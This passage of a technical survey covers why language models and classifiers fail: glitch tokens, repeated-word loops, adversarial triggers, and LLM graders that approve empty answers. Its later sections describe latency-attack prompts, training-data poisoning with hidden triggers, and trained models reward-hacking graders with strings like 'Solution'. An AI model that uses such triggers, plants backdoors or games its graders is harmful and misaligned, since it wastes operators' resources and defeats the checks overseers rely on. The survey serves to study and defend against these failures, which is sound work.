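Repetitive and fluent hallucinations depended on few source tokens to about the same extent. The pattern of dependence stayed more constant in the repetitive ones. This is partly expected, because a system that repeats a phrase will probably draw on the same source words each time. But fluent hallucinations don't repeat and still had an unusually constant pattern, so repetition can't be the whole reason.

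These results depend on the measure. When Xu and colleagues used raw attention weights instead, the pattern was less constant for fluent hallucinations than for good translations. But their preferred measure also worked on hallucinations in unaltered text, where a constant pattern was the most useful feature for a small program trained to detect them.

The fallback explanation therefore needs a correction. The source still affects a hallucinated translation, as the hotel in Stockholm illustrates, but the system gets stuck on a small part of it. (The M2M study can't settle the point, because its detector for detached text looks for low source influence in the first place.)

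### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that a model cannot handle properly. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, using byte-pair encoding. This method starts with small units, such as single bytes, and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear next to each other. A string may be common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get its own token, but rare in the text used to train the model. The model then has few chances to learn what the token stands for.

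Some glitch tokens are by-products of how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, merges short pieces into longer ones. For example, the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B includes "rastructure" as a step towards "Infrastructure". In ordinary text the tokenizer merges "rastructure" into the longer token, so the model seldom receives it on its own.

In *GlitchMiner* (2024), Wu, Gao and colleagues trace wide interest in glitch tokens to "SolidGoldMagikarp". They note that the internal vectors of such tokens often have unusual lengths or positions, as one would expect if training had barely adjusted them.

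Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested every token in three vocabularies on seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 of them. Misspellings and random characters were the most common symptoms, though models also produced repetitive or unrelated text.

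In one case, a user asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered correctly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". After the user deleted the space before the name, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model began writing about curry.

A fallback on frequent text could explain the curry, but it hardly explains the random characters, which are neither common text nor a copy of anything. The model probably can't fall back on copying either, because copying is what failed. Copying should be enough to repeat a word that is in the prompt, since induction heads can copy even meaningless strings. But a copied token helps only if the last layer can turn its vector back into the right word, and that step probably fails for a vector that training has barely changed.

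Wu and colleagues' program finds candidate glitch tokens by looking for those that leave a model most uncertain about its next token, as measured by entropy, when it has to repeat them. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 candidates were real glitch tokens. Uncertainty is evidently common in these failures, although this search would tend to miss tokens that a model confidently mistakes for something else.

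### Splitting the token

If the problem is one badly learned token, spelling the same string with well-learned tokens should help. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the model or the text the user sees. For example, it splits "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library, into several familiar tokens. Before the repair, when the string was a single unfamiliar token, the model described a game about building forts.

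Deleting the merging rule that creates a glitch token, in order to repair it, may break longer words that need the same rule. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model fails to handle. In both models that Tang and colleagues tested this way, deleting the rules broke more tokens than it fixed.

GlitchPatch replaces only glitch tokens and leaves the rules unchanged. It tries different splits of each glitch token on test prompts and stores the best one in a table. Ordinary tokens aren't in the table, so they stay the same.

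| Repair | Llama-3.1-8B: glitch tokens fixed | Qwen3.8-27B: glitch tokens fixed | Ordinary tokens broken (Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the merging rules | 36.8% | 40.7% | 9.7%, 6.5% |
| Undo the last merge in glitch tokens only | 38.4% | 41.9% | none |
| Choose a split for each token (GlitchPatch) | 85.0% | 87.5% | none |

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.1 per cent of glitch tokens on average and lowered their share of the vocabulary from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. It can't repair tokens that are already the smallest units, which made up 5 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

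The text and the weights are the same before and after the repair, so this is strong evidence that the token itself causes the failure. The size of the problem is less certain, because between 15 and 29 per cent of the glitch tokens failed only at counting characters, which is hard for models even with ordinary words. GlitchPatch also chooses its splits using the same three kinds of task that measure its success, though the wording differs.

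A more independent test put glitch tokens in the input for questions about names, exact copying and code completion. Average accuracy across five models rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent. About a third of the answers were still wrong, perhaps because a model that can now process a rare name correctly may still lack information about it.

Tang and colleagues cite user reports to argue that recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, still have glitch tokens. Their source for GPT-6 is a bug report about an "infinite token repetition loop", which many other faults could also have caused.

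### One word, repeated until the model stops repeating it

When asked to keep repeating a word, some models produce a long run of it and then switch to unrelated text. This happens even though no rare token is involved, the instruction is clear, and the model has many earlier repetitions to copy.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the text. An attention head must distribute all of its attention among the tokens, so when none of them is relevant, the attention goes to the sink.

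In Llama 2, the process works as follows.

1. Heads in the first layer prefer to attend to tokens different from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. The result marks it as the first token.
2. In the next layer, a few neurons respond to this mark and add very large values to the token's vector. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons.
3. Heads in later layers then give this token much of their attention.
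4. In a long run of one word, almost everything a late copy can attend to is identical to itself. The first layer gives it nearly the same mark as a first token.
5. The sink neurons respond again, and the copies become false sinks. They draw attention away from the rest of the text, and the output goes astray.

The fourth step follows from how attention combines information. A head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors, one for each token it can see:

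y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, where the weights α add up to one.

If every value vector equals v, then y = v, however the head distributes its weights. A first token also produces y = v, because its only weight is 1. The usual way of encoding positions doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it changes the weights but not the value vectors.

If 20 other tokens come before the repeated word and a head weights every token equally, the repeated word supplies half of the average after 20 copies and 98 per cent after 1,000. A preference for different tokens might give each of the other tokens ten times the weight of a copy, and the repeated word would then supply only 83 per cent after 1,000 copies. False sinks appear after hundreds to thousands of copies, depending on the model.

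### Testing the attention-sink account

Yona and colleagues set the sink neurons in Llama 2 to zero and gave the model prompts that repeated a single word many times. The large vectors shrank for the first token and its copies. This shows that the neurons cause the large vectors, but the test measured only the vectors, not the text the model generated. Yona and colleagues also found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

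Their more precise patch records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where there should be no sink, and sets the neuron to that value at every later token. The first token keeps its sink, and no other token can acquire one through that neuron. In a published example, Llama 1 kept repeating the word "company" with the patch, where it had previously drifted into other text. Scores on five standard tests changed by −1.8 to +1.0 points across three models, and Mistral scored slightly lower on every test.

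The patch supports the account, though the evidence is a set of examples, not a count of how often the patch works. Some words, including "dust", don't create false sinks in Llama 2, and the first layer behaves in this particular way only in that model.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the first step separately in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, which should turn it into a sink if the account is right. They counted the attention heads that gave this token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average.

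| Model | Heads before | Heads after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15% |

Changing the position code of the first token had little effect on its sink, so being alone matters more than being labelled as first. Kiya and colleagues also gave the models 64 copies of one token, without intervening in the computation. In Llama 3.2, every copy developed the outsized values. When they replaced the second or third copy with a different token, the effect disappeared from that point on. Three of the five models consistently behaved this way, while in Mistral and Pythia the result depended on which tokens were used.

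One different token could evidently prevent the effect in the 60 or so copies after it. This agrees with the calculation above, where a little other text delays the effect until there are very many copies.

The link between large vectors and attention sinks is a weaker part of the account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the two usually occur together because of a common design choice about where the network rescales its vectors. When they changed the design, the two no longer occurred together. Shrinking a vector therefore doesn't guarantee that its sink disappears, and the same neurons might not matter in a model with a different design.

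### Why long loops do not end in the same way

The repeated-word effect seems to contradict Chen and Wang's finding that most phrases were locked after 200 copies. One difference is that false sinks took more than 200 copies to appear in the models that Yona and colleagues tested.

The length of the phrase probably matters more. In a loop of twelve different tokens, each token attends to eleven others besides itself, however long the loop runs. The average never approaches the vector of one token, so no copy should look like a first token. If this is right, a loop on a single word might eventually break by itself, while a loop on a sentence would not. Neither team compared the two.

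The fallback explanation doesn't account for why the model stops copying, since the input specifies exactly what to write and copying would produce the right answer. The explanation may still describe what happens afterwards. In one published example, Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem", wrote a bland passage about the United States in the nineteenth century, and then repeated a few of its own sentences about industry and social change.

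### Inputs designed to prevent an ending

People can also search for inputs that keep a model writing, usually to waste the operator's computing time. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), early methods tried to make the end-of-text token less likely, but they became less effective as the output grew. A later method searches instead for prompts that make the model repeat itself in a loop. These prompts produced outputs that reached over 90 per cent of the maximum length, compared with about 20 per cent for the earlier approach, and some also worked on commercial models.

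Self-reinforcement would predict this difference. A prompt that only discourages stopping loses influence as new text accumulates, whereas each repetition in a loop makes another more likely. Copying explains this failure well, and frequent text has little to do with it.

Tampering with the training data can have a similar result. The survey describes cases where changing less than 1 per cent of the training examples made models generate text without stopping once a particular trigger appeared in the input. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. As with the 21 German sentences, the models behave normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the fault.

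## How classifiers and span-selecting models fail on nonsense

Strange inputs also cause errors in classifiers and span-selecting models, which can't loop but can give a normal-looking answer to a meaningless question. A span-selecting model has more possible answers than a classifier, because a passage of n words contains n(n + 1)/2 spans, or 5,050 for 100 words. But each span is a continuous stretch of the passage, so the answer can be a jumble of tokens only if the passage contains one.

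Unless the developers gave the model a way to decline, the only warning a user might get is a low probability for its answer. Experiments from 2018 to 2021 found that this probability was often not low, even when the input was nonsense.

### Questions cut to a single word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from a question one at a time for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They call this input reduction. At each step they removed the least important word, defining importance as

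importance of a word = p(answer | question) − p(answer | question without the word).

One of their models selected answers from the paragraphs in SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. For "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" it chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", it chose the same phrase with a confidence of 0.91.

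The shortened SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words. When people tried to answer such questions, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 81 to 32 per cent. On questions about pictures, their accuracy fell from 76 to 41 per cent.

The model still had the whole paragraph, which probably explains part of the result. A short text about Tesla and Astor's money contains only a few phrases that anyone would ask about, and people still scored 32 per cent with the shortened questions. The method also favours confident answers, because it always removes the word whose removal lowers the model's confidence least. A model can therefore be confident with almost no question, but a random fragment of the question might not produce the same confidence.

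In another example, a paragraph gives the places where the Panthers and the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is about the Broncos. "Broncos" was the first word removed from the question. Without it, a reader could not tell which team the question was about, but the model kept choosing the Broncos' practice ground with a confidence of about 0.9. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would have further helped to test whether the model used the name at all.

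Feng and colleagues then trained the models to give high-entropy predictions on the shortened questions. Accuracy on normal SQuAD questions hardly changed, and the shortest questions that kept the same answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, which is still short but long enough that a question can make sense.

### One phrase that changes many answers

A universal trigger is a fixed word or phrase that pushes a model towards a chosen answer, whatever text it is added to. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for triggers by starting with a filler such as "the the the". Their program estimated which replacement words would make the chosen answer more likely across a batch of examples, swapped in the best ones, and repeated.

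Classifiers tested on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Three models averaged 89.94 per cent accuracy on entailment pairs, but adding a single word in front of the second sentence cut this to 0.55 per cent.

The 0.55 figure matches the average for the word "championship". "Nobody" did even more damage, and one model labelled 99.43 per cent of the entailment pairs as contradictions when it was present. "Nobody" is a less convincing example than "championship", though, because a reader might also take it to deny the rest of the sentence.

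The triggers worked because the models had learned shortcuts from the training data. Some words in SNLI appear much more often with one label than with the others. Pointwise mutual information measures this association:

PMI = log [p(word and label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. "Nobody" has the highest PMI with the contradiction label. Wallace and colleagues could skip the search and use words with high PMI instead. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4 per cent. Ordinary test pairs don't expose such a shortcut because they come from the same source as the training pairs, so the shortcut works on them too.

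On contradiction pairs, the triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 18 points in two models and 19 in the third. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with words shared by both sentences, and a fixed trigger can't add shared words to every pair.

For SQuAD, the researchers added to the passage a trigger containing the answer they wanted the model to select. In the best case, with "why how because to kill american people" in front of the passage, one model chose the last four words as its answer to 72.9 per cent of 155 "why" questions. A longer trigger succeeded 31.6 per cent of the time on the model it was designed for and 49.7 per cent on this one. The researchers then removed words from it while checking the results on this model.

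The words around the answer mattered more than the answer itself. When the researchers replaced the target phrase with "bomb in the classroom", success on the original model rose from 31.6 to 44.5 per cent. When they cut every question to its question word, success reached 96 per cent for "why" and 100 per cent for "who", "when" and "where". The model evidently selected a phrase of the right type in a typical setting. The rest of the question usually, but not reliably, helped it select the correct one.

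The wording of a trigger matters as well as its effect on accuracy. In a small recent replication, *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91 to 9 per cent with the words "sucks lifeless lifeless". A person might also call a review negative if it began like that. Wallace and colleagues had excluded emotive words from their search, and their trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy from 86 to 29 per cent. That drop is smaller, but the classifier's errors are much harder to defend because the trigger expresses no opinion of the film.

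### Sentences in alphabetical order

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, scrambled the input without searching for words that would fool the model. They used RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further as a classifier, and MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. In one pair, scrambling turned the second sentence into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". The model still gave entailment a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the original sentence.

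| Change to the second sentence | Pairs that kept the same label |
|---|---|
| Words in alphabetical order | 79.1% |
| Words in random order | 79.4% |
| Words in reverse order | 76.9% |
| Least important half removed | 69.4% |
| Least important half replaced with random words | 63.0% |
| Least important half replaced with copies of an important word | 49.7% |
| Expected by chance | 33.3% |

The model's average confidence was 98 per cent on the original pairs and 95 per cent on the damaged ones. People chose the correct label for 77 per cent of intact pairs and 35 per cent of damaged ones. Their 35 per cent isn't directly comparable with the model's 79 per cent, because it covers all nine kinds of damage tested, some of which removed words. It is also the share of labels that were correct, while the table shows the share that stayed the same.

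Sorting a sentence keeps all its words, and the words alone can convey much of its meaning. When Gupta and colleagues trained models only on shuffled sentences, the models reached about 97 per cent of the usual accuracy on normal MNLI sentences. The classifiers were using their input but made little use of word order. Similarly, the hallucinating translation systems still depended on a few words of the source sentence.

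Three standard methods for making a model's confidence more realistic barely changed the share of labels that stayed the same. Adding an "invalid" label and training the classifier on damaged text worked much better. The classifier then recognised 97 per cent of damaged pairs, though its accuracy on normal pairs fell from 87.3 to 85.4 per cent. The test used the same kinds of damage as the training, so other nonsense might be harder to recognise.

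### Drift towards one prediction

In these experiments some useful words usually remained. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, examined what happens as inputs become less and less like the training data. They found that predictions often drift towards a constant, and that this constant is close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input:

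best constant = the prediction c that minimises the average loss over all training examples.

A classifier's best constant prediction gives each label a probability equal to that label's share of the training data. If 80 per cent of the examples have the label "no", this prediction gives "no" a probability of 0.8.

The researchers tested networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, using blurred pictures, drawings and other unfamiliar inputs. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a separate small model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the constant.

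Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how a network processes its input. Each layer multiplies a vector by a set of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training adapts the weights to patterns in familiar inputs. A strange input matches those patterns less well, so the product is smaller, and it shrinks further from layer to layer. The biases don't depend on the input, so they don't shrink, and eventually they determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was indeed close to the best constant.

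For example, suppose a toy classifier's biases alone give "no" a probability of 0.8, or log-odds of 1.39, and a clear "yes" input lowers the log-odds by 5.

| Strength of the input's signal | Log-odds of "no" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3.61 | 0.03 |
| 50% | −1.11 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0% | 1.39 | 0.80 |

This seems to conflict with the high confidence that Gupta and colleagues measured. Their film-review classifier chose between two labels, and its confidence on damaged reviews averaged 99 per cent. Drift should have brought that figure closer to 50.

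The likely reason is that text can be nonsense to a reader without being unusual input for the network. A shuffled review keeps all its words, so a classifier that largely ignores word order may process it much as before. Triggers and reduced inputs differ for another reason. Both are found by searching for inputs that have a particular effect on the model. Kang and colleagues found that images altered to fool a classifier also broke the pattern, producing larger internal vectors and predictions that moved away from the constant.

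Their evidence for text is also limited. It comes from one collection of Amazon reviews, and to make the unfamiliar set harder, they kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about misclassified inputs anyway.

Other exceptions depend on what the network has learned. A model that estimated age from photographs gave higher ages as researchers added speckled noise, possibly because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. Drift toward a constant isn't inevitable in theory either. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the outputs of a simple type of network approach a straight line, not a constant, as inputs move further from the origin. Blurred and noisy pictures have a limited range of values, so this result need not conflict with the drift seen on them.

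If drift occurs, developers can make the default answer cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each of ten labels (1 point if right, −4 if wrong) and for declining to answer (0 points). A blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant prediction favours declining. The network declined more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, which had never learned to decline, kept guessing.

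### A constant label and a repeated token

A classifier that answers "no" to one strange input after another resembles a language model that fills a list with "Volans". Both have stopped following the request. The classifier gives a label that was common in its training data, and the language model repeats a word that is common in the text so far.

The causes are different, though. When a looping model produces "Volans", the word becomes input for the next step and makes another "Volans" more likely. A classifier's hundredth "no" doesn't depend on the first ninety-nine, so an ordinary question in the middle of the series would get an ordinary answer. A classifier that drifts also tends to become less confident, whereas a looping model usually becomes more confident.

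Users would also notice a loop more easily than a label that has stopped depending on the input. A loop is visible in a single list, but a single "no" looks normal, so users would have to compare answers to many different inputs to detect the failure.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can also serve as a classifier if it can choose only from a fixed set of answers, such as the letters A to D. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether such a model has a default answer too. They trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second copy's data, the answers to unfamiliar questions, those the model did badly on before this training, were always B or C, in equal numbers.

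On new questions it knew little about, the first copy gave the four letters similar probabilities, while the second divided the probability between B and C. So the model's default came from the difficult training examples, not from the training data as a whole.

In a quiz with free-form answers, the researchers labeled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer mainly to unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model answered "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the subject was familiar.

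Models that grade other models' answers behaved similarly. They gave unfamiliar answers in the test high marks if all the unfamiliar answers in their training were correct, and low marks if all were wrong.

### Graders that approve empty answers

Developers now often use language models to grade answers, both in tests and in training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave graders a question, the correct answer and a response to check. Each grader could reply only YES or NO, and had instructions to say NO if the response was unclear or incomplete. The ten responses the researchers tried, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", contained no answer.

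| Grader | Approved on average | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude's highest approval rate was for a blank space on competition mathematics, although it never approved one on a set of general questions. These models are no longer current, but the failure isn't limited to weak models, since the larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one.

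Removing the question from the grader's input reduced approvals of empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B's approval rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on a set of general reasoning questions. Perhaps the grader solves the question itself, finds that its own solution matches the correct answer, and approves without properly reading the response. This would fit with Qwen approving fewer empty answers on hard AIME problems (54.0 per cent) than on school arithmetic. But Llama-3-70B approved slightly more on the AIME problems than on school arithmetic, so this can't be the whole explanation.

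Training helps more reliably. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers approved only 1.1 per cent of the empty responses. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences such as "To solve the problem, we need to find…", all labelled NO, the rate fell to 0.1 per cent and agreement with human graders hardly changed. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore came from ordinary training in grading.

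*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and found that language models usually err on the side of approval when they grade answers. One exception was AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39 per cent of correct ones.

### When the verdict feeds back

When a model grades many responses in the same conversation, its earlier verdicts become part of its input. Repeating "Answer is A" can make a language model almost certain to write "A" next, so a run of YES verdicts might make another YES more likely. Zhao and colleagues graded each response separately, which prevents this effect, so their results don't test for it.

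Feedback can also occur during training, when a grader's verdicts determine what another model learns. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi report that 94 per cent of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study they reviewed, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty answers.

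In a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and the grader gives each a reward r of 0 or 1. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a tiny constant).

Suppose honest attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time and the grader approves "Solution" 80 per cent of the time. "Solution" will usually score above the group's average, so the model learns to write it more often. If the grader approved it only 20 per cent of the time, training would discourage it. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a model did not exploit a loophole that worked half the time, because the gain was too small.

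Once every answer in the group is "Solution", a consistent grader gives them all the same reward. Each advantage is then zero, so these examples don't push the model to change. This is somewhat like a locked loop, where the sampling rule has removed every alternative. But changing the sampling rule can end a locked loop immediately, while a collapsed model has learned to give the same answer and will need further training to stop.

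In the study with five collapsed runs, retraining the grader to reject the known tricks prevented all eight collapses that wrong approvals had caused across two sets of questions. But a new search found other strings that the retrained graders approved between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

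## How to find out which failure has occurred

Fixing a failure requires diagnosing it first. Someone had to notice that a model's answers had shrunk to "Solution" before anyone could retrain the grader that approved them. The easiest way to notice a failure in generated text is to run a program that checks only the output.

### Detectors that read only the text

Ivgi and colleagues define a diversity score as the number of distinct tokens in a text divided by its length. Wikipedia paragraphs about well-known people almost always scored above 0.6 at lengths of up to 512 tokens, and often between 0.7 and 0.8. When models wrote biographies of the same people, the score fell much faster with length. For the weaker models it dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and Llama 3 8B did only slightly better.

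The score tends to fall as any text gets longer, because common words recur, so it means little unless compared with the score of human text of the same length. It also doesn't depend on word order, so it can't detect token salad. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph turns it into nonsense but leaves its score unchanged.

Other detectors look for exact copies. Pipis and colleagues count an output as looping if the same 30 tokens occur at least 20 times. A 12-token loop meets this rule after 258 tokens, but a repeated 100-token paragraph meets it only after 1,930. Lazaridis and colleagues check whether the output ends with a block of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs three times in a row. A one-word loop also qualifies, because five copies of a one-token word make a five-token block. This rule doesn't flag a refrain in the middle of a song, but it also misses any loop that the model left before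 the end.

Both exact rules fail on the E2B model's list of constellations, which ran "48. Volans; 49. Volans" and so on to 88. If each number, full stop, name and line break is one token, the 41 entries make 164 tokens.

| Test | Result for entries 48 to 88 | Loop found? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct tokens | 44 of 164, or 0.27 | Suspiciously low |
| Same 30 tokens at least 20 times | Every 30-token sequence occurs once | No |
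| Exact repeat at the end | None, because the numbers change | No |
| Identical lines after normalising | 41 in a row | Yes |

The last test is the soft-loop rule that Lazaridis and colleagues use. Their program strips the list markers, converts the text to lower case and makes the spacing consistent, then reports a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines are identical.

A diversity score cutoff based on prose would also flag good lists here. A correct list of 41 different names would score only 84 out of 164, or 0.51, which is below the usual range for Wikipedia.

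Compression handles changing numbers better. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. In the constellation list, it can replace ". Volans" in each later entry and store little more than the new number.

The result is easy to misread because researchers define the compression ratio in opposite ways. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original size, so repetition lowers the ratio. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) divides the original size by the compressed size, so repetition raises it. That paper also joins all of a model's outputs before compressing them, so a model that opens every answer with the same sentence would look repetitive even if it never looped.

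*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that ordinary human writing compressed to 0.541 of its original size on average, and ordinary machine writing to 0.587. The machine text was slightly harder to compress, even though GPT-2 predicted it better. A small difference in compression therefore doesn't indicate looping, and two measures of predictability can give conflicting results for the same text.

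None of these methods finds a loop in which the wording keeps changing. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use a second model to turn each paragraph of a chain of thought into a vector. They flag a paragraph if its vector is almost identical to that of an earlier one (similarity of at least 0.99). They use "word salad" to mean repetition, not incoherent text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the flagged paragraphs held 57 to 63 per cent of the tokens that three small DeepSeek models wrote under greedy decoding. But the method is too slow to run while a model is writing, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of paragraphs. A thousand paragraphs need almost 500,000 comparisons.

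### How often the detectors are wrong

Lazaridis and colleagues checked their detector against human judgement. Reviewers who didn't know the detector's results read 81 outputs. They agreed on 69, and a further judgement settled the other 12. In total, people found repetition in 44 outputs.

| | People found repetition | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Detector found a loop | 36 | 5 |
| Detector found none | 8 | 32 |

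Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are right, here 36/41, or 0.878. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 36/44, or 0.818.

The program's rules explain these errors. In four of the five false alarms, the model was checking its work line by line, and the program's stripping left those lines empty. The fifth was a long row of separator characters. All eight missed cases repeated long blocks that either exceeded 40 tokens or varied slightly between copies.

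Antidoom, a detector from the company Liquid AI, raised only one false alarm on the same outputs but missed 18 cases, 12 of which were lists like the one that ended in Volans. On 400 answers from another model, Qwen3.5-4B, however, it flagged 181, compared with 74 for the Gemma detector. The two programs find different kinds of repetition, so which one flags more answers depends on how a model tends to fail.

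The number of loops found depends on how a loop is defined, even within one program. Chen and Wang counted loops in 1,780 answers and found 309 when they required at least three copies, but 169 when they required ten copies and at least 150 tokens. With the DRY penalty switched on, the counts fell to 129 and 90, reductions of 58 and 47 per cent. Because DRY reduced loops under both definitions, comparisons between settings are safer to rely on than the rates themselves.

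### Signals from inside the model

Anyone who can run the model can look at its token probabilities. Duan and colleagues found that the entropy of these probabilities dropped towards zero when a loop began, while the score of the top token rose sharply. They also compared the model's internal vectors for a token that recurred in each cycle, such as a "But" that opened each new paragraph, and found that the vectors were nearly identical after several cycles.

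Token salad usually has high surprise. Recording entropy as well helps to separate two causes. If entropy is also high, the model's distribution was spread out, so an unlikely draw is to be expected. If entropy is low and the software still picked an improbable token, either the draw was very unlucky or the software is at fault. Top-p sampling allows a firmer test, because a token outside the permitted set should never appear. Even one such token is evidence of a fault or a wrong setting.

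Such checks need a reliable copy of the model, which can compute the probability of every token in a finished answer in one pass. Chen and Wang compared their own calculations with llama.cpp's at 5,049 positions. The two always agreed on whether the loop's next token was the only candidate, and their probabilities for that token differed by at most 0.019. Chen and Wang had to switch off the reuse of stored calculations between requests because the reuse shifted the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens by up to 0.14. Small disagreements between two copies are therefore normal.

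Entropy and surprise each reduce the model's state to one number. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, or hidden states, can use much more information. Duan and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on two models to distinguish looping text from normal reasoning, and all of them were right at least 99 per cent of the time. This is of limited use because once the model is looping, the repetition is usually visible in the text.

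Xie and colleagues run a simple classifier on the model's hidden state at each paragraph break during generation. If the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row, the program cuts the text and prompts the model to continue from there with a fixed token budget. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy was between 90 and 94 per cent under greedy decoding, but it fell to 78 per cent on AIME problems at a temperature of 0.6.

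The labels may explain that drop. Xie and colleagues labelled everything after the start of a loop in the training data as repetition, reasoning that models rarely escape. That is roughly true under greedy decoding, where 82 to 98 per cent of this model's later paragraphs were near-copies. On AIME at a temperature of 0.6, only 14 per cent were. The model had usually escaped the loop, so cutting the text off there could remove good work.

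The classifier shows only that the models' hidden states differ when text repeats, which would happen in almost any network that processes its own output. This is not enough to support the researchers' description of the models as "self-aware" of their loops.

### Why low entropy is not knowledge

Low entropy in a loop is poor evidence that the model knows the answer. After twenty entries of "Volans", copying alone can make the next "Volans" almost certain, whatever the model has learned about constellations. On short factual questions, high probability may well be a sign that the answer is right.

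Averaging surprise over the whole answer makes the problem worse. Suppose the first 100 tokens average 2 bits of surprise each, and the model then loops for 900 tokens at 0.01 bits each. The average for the whole answer is (200 + 9)/1,000, or about 0.21 bits. A program that favors low average surprise would rank this answer above a correct one that stopped after 100 tokens with an average of 2 bits.

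Entropy is more informative the first time a name appears, before the model has a copy to imitate. Even then, it can be low because of grammar or a common opening word rather than because the model knows the fact. Asking the question several times in separate conversations avoids both problems. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, which shows it was guessing, however confident each answer was. Matching answers are weaker evidence that a model knows the fact, because it can also consistently repeat a false belief, such as that a seahorse emoji exists.

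### An early warning

Statement loops often begin with failed restarts in varied wording, so Duan and colleagues tried to predict the loops before the wording repeats. They used the cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which detects a lasting change in a noisy series of measurements.

1. For each sentence i, the program averages the hidden states of its tokens in the last layer, giving a vector hᵢ.
2. The linear classifier turns this vector into a score, xᵢ = w·hᵢ + b, where w and b come from training. A positive score means that the sentence resembles looping text.
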